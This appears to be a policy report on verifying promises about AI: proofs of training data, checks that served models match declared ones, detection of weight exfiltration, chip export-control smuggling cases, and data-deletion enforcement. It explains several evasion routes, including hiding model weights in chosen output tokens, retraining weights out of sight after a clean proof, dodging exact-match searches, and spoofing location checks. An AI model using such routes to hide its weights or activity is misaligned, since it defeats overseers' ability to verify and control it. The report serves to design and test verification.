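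The system adds fairly little overhead. Liu and Sharma tested it on models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, split across two chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The overhead can be higher in set-ups that don't split the work across chips this way. Nobody has shown that these figures hold for a frontier run on thousands of chips. A 19% slowdown on a $100 million run would be expensive, though a developer facing a $120 million penalty might accept it.

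The weakest point for enforcing a contract or treaty is the signing program, which runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma protect it by scrambling its code, and they assume that the trainer can neither forge its behaviour nor extract it. That seems reasonable for academics competing on a public leaderboard, but a company with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake could spend months taking the program apart, and a state could spend years. Liu and Sharma also describe a version that replaces the scrambled program with a cryptographic proof, but it would run more slowly.

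The record can show that a passage was absent as well as present, because the software stores a hash for every stretch of tokens of a set length. But it only finds exact matches. If the set length is about 650 tokens, roughly the 500-word limit in the publisher's contract, a developer could evade the search by changing one word in every few paragraphs. A shorter length makes this harder but produces more innocent matches, because many books contain the same quotations and stock phrases.

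The verifier also needs to check the starting weights. If they come from a model that already trained on the books, the finished model will still contain what that model learned from them, even if the developer is honest about every later step. Liu and Sharma give the verifier the starting weights to inspect. For a model trained from scratch, Choi and colleagues' rule that the seed must fix the starting weights would be a stronger safeguard.

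### Proofs that hide the data

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the data behind it. The developer would publish hash commitments to its data and weights, then prove that training on exactly those data produced those weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which an auditor can then ask for any calculation on the hidden data, together with a proof that the answer is right. The publisher could ask how many passages from its books the data contain and learn only the number.

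To make such a proof, the developer's software writes each training step as a huge set of equations. There are too many for the verifier to check one by one, so the verifier uses random challenges instead. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains one such method, *sumcheck*, which suits the long sums that make up most of a model's arithmetic. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the developer answers with a short formula. Each round halves the size of the problem, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A developer who cheats anywhere will almost certainly give an inconsistent answer.

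Producing the proof is slow, although checking it is quick. AI chips are designed for short, rounded numbers, while many of these proofs use exact numbers about 256 bits long. The proof must also account for every intermediate result. One fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model produces about 2.9 terabytes of these results, so the software has to process the model one layer at a time.

Researchers have measured how much computation these proofs take on small models and light forms of fine-tuning. *zkDL* (2023) and *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) both proved full training steps on networks with 10 million parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the large model unchanged. VeriLoRA, which Xia and colleagues reviewed and tested, also covers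 low-rank fine-tuning, but for larger models.

| System | What it proves | Model size | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One full training step | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | One full training step, joined to the proof of all earlier steps | 10 million | 22 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One low-rank fine-tuning step | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
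| VeriLoRA | One low-rank fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes |

The systems use different hardware and methods, so the times aren't directly comparable. Abbaszadeh and colleagues' system is slow partly because it keeps the proof compact. The final proof is 1.36 megabytes however long the training run is, and a verifier can check it in about a tenth of a second.

This overhead is starting to look manageable for fine-tuning. At 17 seconds a step, proving 10,000 steps would take about two days. But it still looks too high for full training of a frontier model. VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long to prove a step as to run it. At that ratio, proving a run of 10²⁵ operations would take the equivalent of 10²⁸ operations, ten times the highest ceiling in the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten listed.

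One way around this is to prove something easier. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. Despite the system's name, this does not prove how the model was trained. For the main operations in a model with 13 billion parameters, the proof took 131 seconds, however long training had lasted. An auditor could use the system to run a membership test on a secret model. The developer couldn't fake the score, but it would still be weak evidence that a book was absent from the training data.

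### A projection for frontier models

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang set out a plan for proving full training runs at the largest scale. They project that it would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, and that a working version would take around 36 months to build.

Sampling reduces how much of the computation the developer has to prove. During training, the developer publishes hashes of selected intermediate results, while network taps record the traffic between servers. The auditor later picks a step and some random entries in its results. The developer runs that step again on ordinary chips and produces a zero-knowledge proof for those entries only. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the probability that a random sample of 4,605 misses them all is about 10⁻²⁰.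 The proofs would also carry a running total of the computing used, so a developer that exceeded an agreed limit within that training run couldn't produce valid proofs.

Only part of this is based on measurements. The largest overhead comes from making the chips give exactly the same result each time, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured at 1.6% to 8.2% on a model with 7 billion parameters running on eight H100s. The figure for 405 billion parameters is based on the assumption that this overhead stays about the same on a cluster thousands of times larger. That may be optimistic, since some ways of splitting a model across chips lose 64% to 89% of their communication speed when results have to be exactly repeatable.

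They list thirteen open problems, and consider a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass (the part of a training step that works out how to adjust each weight) the riskiest. They write that nobody has demonstrated one for a model with a million parameters or more. This seems to conflict with the two systems that proved full training steps with 10 million parameters, unless they mean proofs of the rounded arithmetic that chips perform. Their plan also leaves out reinforcement learning and *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Many of the most capable models rely on one or both, so even if the plan fully succeeded, it would miss much of current frontier training.

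Proofs of this kind cannot show where the declared data came from. If a developer trained on another model's summaries and imitations of the publisher's books, the proof would still be valid, and a search for exact passages would find nothing.

### Is this the model that customers get?

A clean training record is of little use if the developer serves customers a different model. Providers have commercial reasons to do this. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists cheaper substitutes a provider could run under the same name, including a smaller model, one that skips some layers, and one with weights rounded to fewer digits. If only a small share of answers come from a substitute, customers can't tell from the text.

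A customer working alone can statistically compare the provider's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), one such test, using an average of ten samples per prompt, detected a range of changes with a median success rate of 77.4%. But the test requires the original weights. If those are secret, the customer can only compare current answers with earlier ones, which shows that something changed but not which version the provider declared.

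With some cooperation from the provider, a verifier can do much better. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores before picking the highest. The noise comes from a seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should get nearly the same answer. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) feed the provider's answer through a trusted copy of the model and check whether the copy would have picked each token. In their tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and nearly all the mismatches came from rounding when the top scores were almost tied.

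A substitute produces more and larger mismatches. When a provider rounded the weights to 4 bits, 300 tokens were enough to tell the difference almost every time. Smaller changes were harder to detect, especially when the verifier used a different kind of chip. The check requires nothing extra from the provider and needs only a sample of the answers. It would also catch honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that made its models' answers worse for weeks before anyone identified it.

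The verifier has to sample answers given to real customers, because a provider that can recognise the verifier's own questions can send those to the declared model and everyone else's to the substitute. Picking old answers at random from a network tap's record avoids this problem. The trusted copy could run on the isolated computers in Cankaya's design, so the weights never leave the provider's building.

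Zero-knowledge proofs can serve the same purpose without a trusted copy, and the time they take is falling quickly. An early system needed about 800 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters, or 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, according to Karvonen and colleagues. Xia and colleagues list a newer commercial system that proves 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters on a single H100.

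### Copies and descendants

Developers also want to know whether someone else's model derives from theirs, which a *lineage test* can estimate. For example, the developer could run one if the contractor from the first section launched its own model a year after certifying that it had deleted the developer's.

The simplest version compares the models' weights. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have almost unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned copy stays close to its original. Two unrelated lists of a billion random numbers typically have a correlation of around 0.00003, so even a correlation of 0.001 would be very hard to explain by chance. But a thief can reorder the parts of a model, which changes the position of every weight without changing the model's answers, so a robust test has to match up the parts first.

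Other tests need only the suspect model's answers. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 method by Kuditipudi and colleagues that looks for faint traces left in a model by the order of its training texts. If the developer shuffled those texts at random and kept the order secret, a separately trained model should not show the same pattern, but a descendant might.

A thief can still avoid producing related weights by training a new model from scratch on the stolen model's answers. Lineage tests also require a suspect model to examine, so they can help once the contractor sells or publishes something, but they can't find a stolen file that the contractor never uses.

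It is easier to stop weights from getting out in the first place. A model that serves customers sends out large amounts of text every day, and someone who controls the server could hide the weights in it by choosing slightly different words. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) limit this with the seed check, which leaves little room for a hidden message because the seed and the model almost completely determine each token. On a model with 30 billion parameters, they cut the share of traffic that could carry stolen data to below 0.5%. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one, and by then the model might be out of date.

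This protects a developer from thieves, but it does little to hold the developer to its own promises. A developer that wants a secret second copy of its weights can use a backup instead of hiding the weights in answers to customers. Rinberg and colleagues name stolen backups and break-ins at the development stage as separate routes that need other defences.

### Why nobody can prove that no copy exists

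The contractor's promise to keep no copy is the hardest one in this field to check, because nobody can prove that they don't have a file. Anyone who has one can act as if they didn't. Proving that you do have a file is easy, since the verifier can ask for a hash of some randomly chosen parts, which only somebody with the file can give.

Suppose that an honest contractor has deleted every copy, and a dishonest one has deleted every copy except one on a drive in a desk at home. The developer can test any computer it knows about, ask any question and demand any calculation. The dishonest contractor does what the honest one would do and never touches the drive. The developer therefore gets the same answers from both, so they either both pass a test or both fail it, however strict it is. In the sampling formula, the recognition rate is zero, so no number of checks is enough.

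The memory check with random data, extended to all of a device's storage, can show that the device is clean, but only if it is available for testing. Showing that no copy exists anywhere would require a complete list of the world's storage devices, or at least of those the contractor could have reached. The same limit applies when regulators order companies to delete models, and it would have applied to the export classification for weights that the United States introduced and later withdrew.

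A verifier who starts early enough can instead check whether a copy ever had a chance to get out. If the weights have only been in a sealed room since the day of training, with a tap on every cable and a search of everyone who leaves, then deleting them in that room is good evidence that they are gone. A lapse in security on any one day weakens that evidence. This method can't work for a contractor that has already held the weights on ordinary servers for a year.

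A hidden copy of a model becomes easier to find when somebody uses it. Serving a large model to many customers takes chips and power, and lineage tests can be run on its answers. A copy used by a few people inside one company leaves much less evidence.

Copies also limit what a proof about training can achieve, because anyone who has the finished weights can train them further. Suppose that the developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on clean data and produces a flawless zero-knowledge proof for every step. It then copies the weights to another building and trains them briefly on the publisher's 500 million tokens. This takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. A hundred H100s, which would fit in a single shipping container, could in principle finish in under four hours. If only the developer's own staff use the new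 version, there are no answers to customers to check. The proof of the original run remains valid, but it doesn't cover the later training.

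## Does a check reach the real object? The record of export controls

Paperwork and visits can fail in the same way as that proof, by covering the wrong object. A buyer's declaration or an inspector's count can prevent smuggling only if it covers the servers the manufacturer shipped. Supporters of attestation and inspection tend to assume that it does. Supporters of technical verification reply that a covert cheater first attacks the link between the check and the shipped servers, so a check has to test something that the real object can do and a substitute can't.

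US export controls on AI chips are a good test of who is right because the promise to keep the chips out of China is simple, inspectors can physically examine the chips, and smugglers can make a lot of money.

### Licences, declarations and visits

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the controls in four main steps:

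1. **Licence.** An exporter needs permission to send the chips to China or another restricted country. Until November 2026, it could generally ship them to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence.
2. **End-use statement.** The buyer declares in writing who will use the chips and for what.
3. **Due diligence.** The exporter looks for signs that the declaration is false, such as hidden Chinese owners.
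4. **End-use check.** After delivery, an official may visit the buyer to see whether the declaration is true.

Each step relies on the one before. The buyer writes the statement, the exporter investigates that buyer, and the official visits the address the buyer gives. A smuggler who sets up a convincing buyer can therefore prepare for both the investigation and the visit.

BIS can't visit everyone. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by Avellar, describes an agency with a small budget and outdated technology. Because on-site inspections take so much labour, the paper recommends them mainly for high-risk exports. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar expects a gap to remain even if Congress provides it. Private auditors could do some of the work, though BIS has no system for accrediting them.

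BIS also uses trade data, intelligence, tips from industry and companies' reports of their own violations. Justice Department indictments and investigative journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, but a lot of smuggling still succeeds. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If they were all as fast as an H100 and worked together in one cluster, they could in principle finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in under a month.

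That estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to infer the hidden trade from the part investigators discovered. An earlier simulation by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) produced estimates from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips a year. Even the low hundreds of thousands would mean buyers have broken the promise on a large scale while the paperwork looked fine.

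### Dummy servers in a warehouse

The most detailed account of how this can happen comes from a New York case. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer to China. They are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the company's co-founder and a board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker.

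Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme. The account below comes from the prosecutors, who have not yet had to prove it at trial.

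According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, order the servers as if for its own use. Its executives and the defendants prepared false records that showed Company-1 as the end user. The servers, many of them assembled in the United States, went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth reached China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

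Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious as the orders grew, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to the summary of the indictment in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Due diligence had worked up to this point, but Liaw and Chang, whom it threatened, had the authority to overrule it and allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, controlled access to the sites and helped to produce false leases, so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for all the servers it was buying.

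Super Micro's auditors still had to see some servers, so the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working copies of the company's products and showed them to the auditors in August 2025. The auditors counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

In December the Commerce Department planned an inspection of its own. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same dummies, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Prosecutors also say Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

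In its account, the Justice Department does not explain what started the investigation. It describes evidence including the camera footage and encrypted messages in which the defendants discussed quantities, destinations in China and how to hide the scheme. None of this evidence came from counting servers or reading Company-1's declarations.

Supporters of attestation can fairly answer that the false declarations are now helping the prosecution. Without them, the defendants could more easily have argued that they sold to a real customer and didn't know where the servers went next. The main export-control charge carries up to 20 years in prison, but that didn't prevent the alleged scheme, and the servers were already in China before anyone was charged.

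### What 2,107 counted servers prove

The size of the August count makes it look thorough. Suppose that all 2,107 servers were dummies and that each look at one had an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The auditors would then have missed every dummy with probability

0.99²¹⁰⁷

or less than one in a billion. If the allegations are true, the looks were obviously not independent, and convincing dummies brought the recognition rate down to effectively zero. A complicit auditor would have had the same effect, and the indictment leaves open how much of the failure was due to good copies and how much to bad faith.

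An auditor could have run a much more effective test with far less work by picking a few serial numbers at random, having those servers plugged in, and requesting from each chip a report signed with its built-in key. An empty case has no chip to produce that report. If every server was a dummy, one test would have been enough to show it was fake. If only a tenth were dummies, testing 29 servers at random would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one.

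A smuggler could respond by connecting the dummy over a network to the real server in China, which would sign the report. The auditor can defeat this by timing the reply, as in ping-based location verification. Copying the chip's key would be more serious, since the smuggler could then sign from inside the warehouse.

Boxed servers also give a cheater an excuse. Honest buyers store equipment while they wait for a building or a power connection, so finding servers in a warehouse doesn't prove cheating. But if each held eight chips, a common design, the 2,107 servers would need about 17 megawatts to run. The auditor could have asked an electricity company, rather than Company-1, whether anyone had ordered that much power. The allegedly false leases would have done little to mislead an auditor who checked this way.

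### Buyers that exist mainly on paper

Smugglers don't always need dummies. In a Florida case, prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, a company that had never completed a property deal, bought chips bound for China. In Los Angeles, shipments left the United States with seemingly valid paperwork that named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. In Houston, prosecutors say a warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and relabelled the goods with an invented brand, SANDKYAN.

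Simple questions could have stopped the Florida purchase. Avellar recommends that exporters compare a buyer's declared use with public evidence of its business, which would count against a property company with no property deals. This works less well against a smuggler who buys an established technology firm, or against a genuine firm that starts smuggling later. Avellar accepts that exporters can use identity checks to screen customers before export but not to monitor what happens afterwards.

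In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. If that is true, a visitor who asked to see five of the 130 at random would have had about a 99% chance of picking at least one that was missing. Sampling is easy in a case like this, but the visitor would also have to make sure that the five servers they were shown were the five they had asked for.

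Records that smugglers don't write can also reveal diversion. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace how restricted chips probably reach Chinese users. The routes include university purchases, shipments through Southeast Asia and a chip importer with $4.6 billion in trade. Smugglers can forge an end-use statement much more easily than they can stop a Chinese university from recording its purchases. But these records usually appear after the chips have arrived, and smugglers can learn to avoid appearing in them.

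US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The devices can track goods beyond the address on the paperwork, unless smugglers find the devices. A tracker in the packaging is no use once someone repacks the servers, as Company-1 allegedly did.

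### Comparing visits with pings

CSET compared the main ways to locate exported chips against four criteria. It concluded that two methods were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

| Method | How it locates a chip | Met all four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Somebody visits the site | Yes |
| Ping-based location | Servers time the chip's signed reply | Yes |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the site on camera | No |
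| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends hardware to an inspector | No |
| Inventory software | The owner's systems list what is where | No |
| Satellite positioning | A receiver picks up GPS signals | No |
| Network topology | The networks a chip connects to suggest where it is | No |

Every method that failed fell short on security, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate. A video tour has the same weakness as the warehouse in the Super Micro case, because the owner chooses what to show. Avellar adds that an owner could generate the video with AI instead of building dummies.

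CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions to estimate what each of the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more chips per dollar than pings did.

Pings won in every scenario, but that result depends on the detection rates put into the simulation. It would take experiments to measure how often inspectors notice good dummies or how often smugglers could copy a chip's key. If inspectors do worse than expected, pings have an even bigger advantage, but they could lose most of it if smugglers learn to copy keys cheaply. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner that the effect on smugglers is partly unknowable. Location checks would raise smugglers' costs and give BIS leads to investigate, but nobody can say how many smugglers would give up.

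Pings also miss chips that nobody has switched on. Avellar notes that they reveal little during shipping and storage, which is when the Super Micro servers allegedly disappeared. The 2,107 servers would not have answered a ping, but neither would real servers stored in a warehouse. A deadline would help. If every chip had to answer within, say, 90 days of delivery, the smugglers would have had to explain each late server, and BIS would have known which warehouse to visit and which serial numbers to ask for.

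### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require checks of this kind. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In November negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The bill as introduced would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

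According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a "chip security mechanism" could be facility inspections, company attestations or ping-based location, and the Commerce Department could satisfy the bill by choosing any one of them. The department could therefore comply by asking for more of the declarations and warehouse visits that allegedly failed in the Super Micro case.

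Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. A surprise audit would have given Sun less time to use the hair dryer, but the dummies from August were still available in December.

Chip companies have argued that tracking may not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked. But the company has since decided to require its tracking software at many foreign data centres, so infeasibility is now a weak objection to basic location checks. It is still reasonable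 to doubt that these checks would withstand a determined smuggler.

Another worry is that a tracking system could be used to spy on chips or turn them off. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from an advocacy group that supports the bill, points to a clause that rules out reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or *geofencing*, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. The clause answers the fear about what the law would demand, but it doesn't entirely answer the warning in the R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* that tracking would give attackers a new target. Even without a kill switch, a central list of where the world's AI chips are and who owns them would be worth stealing.

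Foreign buyers may care more about who runs the servers that ping their chips than about what the bill says. In Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025), an expert named Villasenor shares the chip companies' worry about surveillance and adds that restrictions give China more reason to invest in its own technology. Supporters answer that the alternative is worse for these buyers. According to the CAIS Action Fund, without location checks BIS must either restrict exports broadly or accept large-scale smuggling. A Malaysian data centre that can prove where its chips are has a better case for being allowed to buy more.

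Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, verified before the chip could connect. This would catch stolen chips that smugglers keep away from the checking servers, but it would also bring back a much stronger form of the kill-switch objection, because a system that can refuse to let a chip start can stop a customer's business by mistake.

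### Who is using the chip?

None of these checks would help if the chip stays in Singapore and the customer is in Beijing. A company can rent computing power in a foreign data centre, send its data and program there over the internet, and download the finished weights. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* illustrates this with a chip in Singapore that might serve an American cloud company or train models for an intermediary with ties to China, and a ping would return the same location in both cases.

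This kind of renting was often legal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that BIS spent part of 2026 mapping how Chinese AI companies rent Nvidia chips abroad, after a Chinese model, Kimi K3, drew attention to the gap.

On 19 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to close the remote access gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers these companies' subsidiaries, wherever they are. A data centre that served these customers before the rule has 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand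 and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, or TPP. To find a chip's TPP, one multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so

1,000 × 16 = 16,000 TPP

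and

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips

For the newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP each, the limit is around 330 chips. Staying under the limit still allows serious work, since 750 H100s running at full speed could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in about five months.

The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a cluster between two connected buildings. But a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Splitting one large training run across the ten sites would be slow and awkward, though the company could easily use them to serve customers or run many smaller experiments.

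The word "knowledge" matters even more than the number. In US export law, it includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a court can infer this awareness if a person deliberately avoided the facts. An exporter therefore can't protect itself by refusing to ask who the data centre's customers are. But an exporter that asks and receives a convincing lie doesn't have knowledge, so against a covert cheater the rule works about as well as the questions that exporters and data centres ask their customers.

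Those questions are hard to answer by technical means. The operator can see the customer's name, payments and internet traffic, but a front company can supply a respectable name and a local bank account, and route its traffic through a third country. Chip logs and network taps could show that the customer ran a large training job, but not whose job it was, because ownership depends on contracts and people. An investigator with access to company registers and bank records is likely to be more useful for checking this promise than a better chip.

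BIS used the same rule to stop controlling model weights directly. The rule removes export classification 4E091, which a January 2025 regulation had created for them. This changes little in practice, because BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that regulation. But it means the US now uses export controls to try to check chips and access to chips rather than model weights.

### A trial with planted fakes

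How often these checks reach the real object is something that researchers could measure. An independent team could take a site with 1,000 servers and secretly replace 50 of them, using ten each of five kinds of substitute:

- empty cases with genuine labels
- working servers with cheaper chips
- real servers carrying another server's serial number
- servers borrowed from another company for the day
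- shells connected to a real server in a different country

Officials would then carry out an ordinary end-use check without knowing how many substitutes there were, and ideally without knowing that the visit was a trial. Other teams would check the same site with pings and signed reports. The organisers would record how many substitutes of each kind each team found, and how many genuine servers it mistook for substitutes.

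If inspectors found all 50 substitutes, the organisers could be 95% confident that the recognition rate for that mixture was at least 94%. If they found all ten of any one kind, the organisers could only be confident that the rate for that kind was above 74%, so they would need to repeat the trial at several sites. The organisers should report results for each kind separately, because a smuggler will use whichever one inspectors miss most often.

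To test the checks on users, investigators could, with the government's permission, register front companies with concealed Chinese owners, try to rent more than 750 H100s' worth of computing, and count how many data centre operators noticed who owned them.

If ordinary officials found nearly all the substitutes, the supporters of visits would be right, and it would make sense to respond to smuggling by paying for more officials. If officials missed the empty cases but signed reports exposed them, the Commerce Department should require signed reports and use its officials to follow up on failures. If the team fooled the officials and also faked the signed reports, for instance by copying keys, spending more on either method would be hard to justify until engineers had fixed the weakness.

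CSET recommends letting companies try different methods of location verification before BIS makes any of them compulsory. That period would be a good time to run such a trial, as long as somebody other than the companies plants the fakes.

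## Who sets the terms of the check? The record of privacy enforcement

If the prosecutors are right, the "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case was an extreme version of a normal arrangement. A company that needs an outside check usually chooses and pays the auditor. It also supplies most of the evidence and often the standard. Supporters of audits believe good rules can fix this, for instance by making auditors test a safeguard instead of asking managers whether it works. Sceptics reply that such rules don't change who pays, so an auditor who wants to be rehired can follow every rule and still ask gentler questions.

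Privacy regulators have relied on signed statements and outside assessments for more than a decade. Facebook's dealings with the consultancy Cambridge Analytica show how both methods worked in the same case.

### Three assurances about Facebook data

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, had a survey firm pay about 270,000 Facebook users to take a personality quiz. His app also collected data about their friends, tens of millions of people who had never seen the quiz. Kogan predicted their personalities from the pages they liked. He then broke Facebook's rules for developers by selling his predictions about roughly 30 million Americans to Cambridge Analytica, which used them to target political advertising.

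*The Guardian* reported on the arrangement on 11 December 2015. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2019), described what happened next in a complaint against Facebook. Facebook told Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data. Both told Facebook that December that Kogan had handed over only personality scores, and Cambridge Analytica later said it had deleted what it received. In June 2016 Kogan signed a certificate that he had deleted everything, but in the same document he admitted that he had also given Cambridge Analytica names, birthdays, locations and likes. The December statements were therefore false. Facebook then waited ten months for a certificate from Cambridge Analytica.

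The firm's chief executive, Alexander Nix, signed that certificate in April 2017. He stated that the firm had permanently deleted all the app's data from active and redundant storage. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later reported to Parliament that his staff had searched the servers by keyword in early 2016, but were still deleting databases and backup files around the date of the certificate, including a database called "kogan_import" (ICO, 2020). The firm's earlier assurance had therefore been wrong. Having to sign a formal certificate may have prompted the second clean-up, which would be a point in favour of attestation.

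Even a thorough clean-up would have covered only one holder of the data. Kogan had also shared it with another company and two universities, and the ICO found copies in personal email accounts. Facebook had also asked Cambridge Analytica to delete anything derived from the data, but the ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) reports that employees confirmed some of the firm's statistical models might have survived. The US Federal Trade Commission's complaint, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC*, alleges that other people or organisations still had the data, or models based on it, after both men had certified deletion.

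Facebook did little to confirm any of this. The SEC's account of its response includes requests, a settlement and certificates, but no inspection of Cambridge Analytica's servers. Facebook also had evidence in its own systems that the scores might still be in use. From August to November 2016, some of its advertising staff knew that Cambridge Analytica was naming audiences after personality traits for certain clients. Facebook sent forensic auditors to the firm's London office only in March 2018, after new press reports, and the ICO asked them to leave because it was applying for a search warrant. The ICO later reviewed 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data.

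Cambridge Analytica faced almost no penalty for its false assurances. The firm was insolvent by May 2018, and the ICO dropped a planned large fine because the firm's creditors would have borne the cost. A British court fined its affiliate £18,000 for ignoring an order about one professor's request for his data. British authorities also banned Nix from serving as a company director for seven years over various conduct issues. None of the FTC's three charges against the firm concerned the deletion certificate.

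### Orders to destroy a model

The FTC did address the surviving models. As Phillips explains in *Opinion of the Commission*, the agency ordered Cambridge Analytica and its successors in November 2019 to destroy the quiz data and anything derived even partly from it, including algorithms and equations. Without such an order, a company that obtains data illegally can delete the data and keep most of its value in a model. The FTC has since used the same remedy against other companies.

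| Company | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to destroy | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Telling quiz-takers it would not collect identifying information, then collecting it | The quiz data and any algorithms or equations derived from it | Access to records and monitoring by the FTC |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misleading users of its photo app about face recognition, and keeping photos from closed accounts | Those photos, face data taken without consent, and models developed with users' photos | Sworn written statements |
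| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Collecting data from children on a weight-loss app without their parents' consent | The improperly collected data and any models built with it | Sworn written statement |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Using face recognition in shops that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters | The images and any models derived from them | Sworn written statement, plus requests for written confirmation from outside firms that had received images |

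A false statement to the FTC under penalty of perjury is riskier than a false certificate to Facebook. But the FTC still relied mostly on the company's word, and the ICO relied mostly on the word of the people it had contacted during its investigation, whom it required to certify deletion. For hidden copies, the regulators had little alternative, since nobody can prove that a copy doesn't exist.

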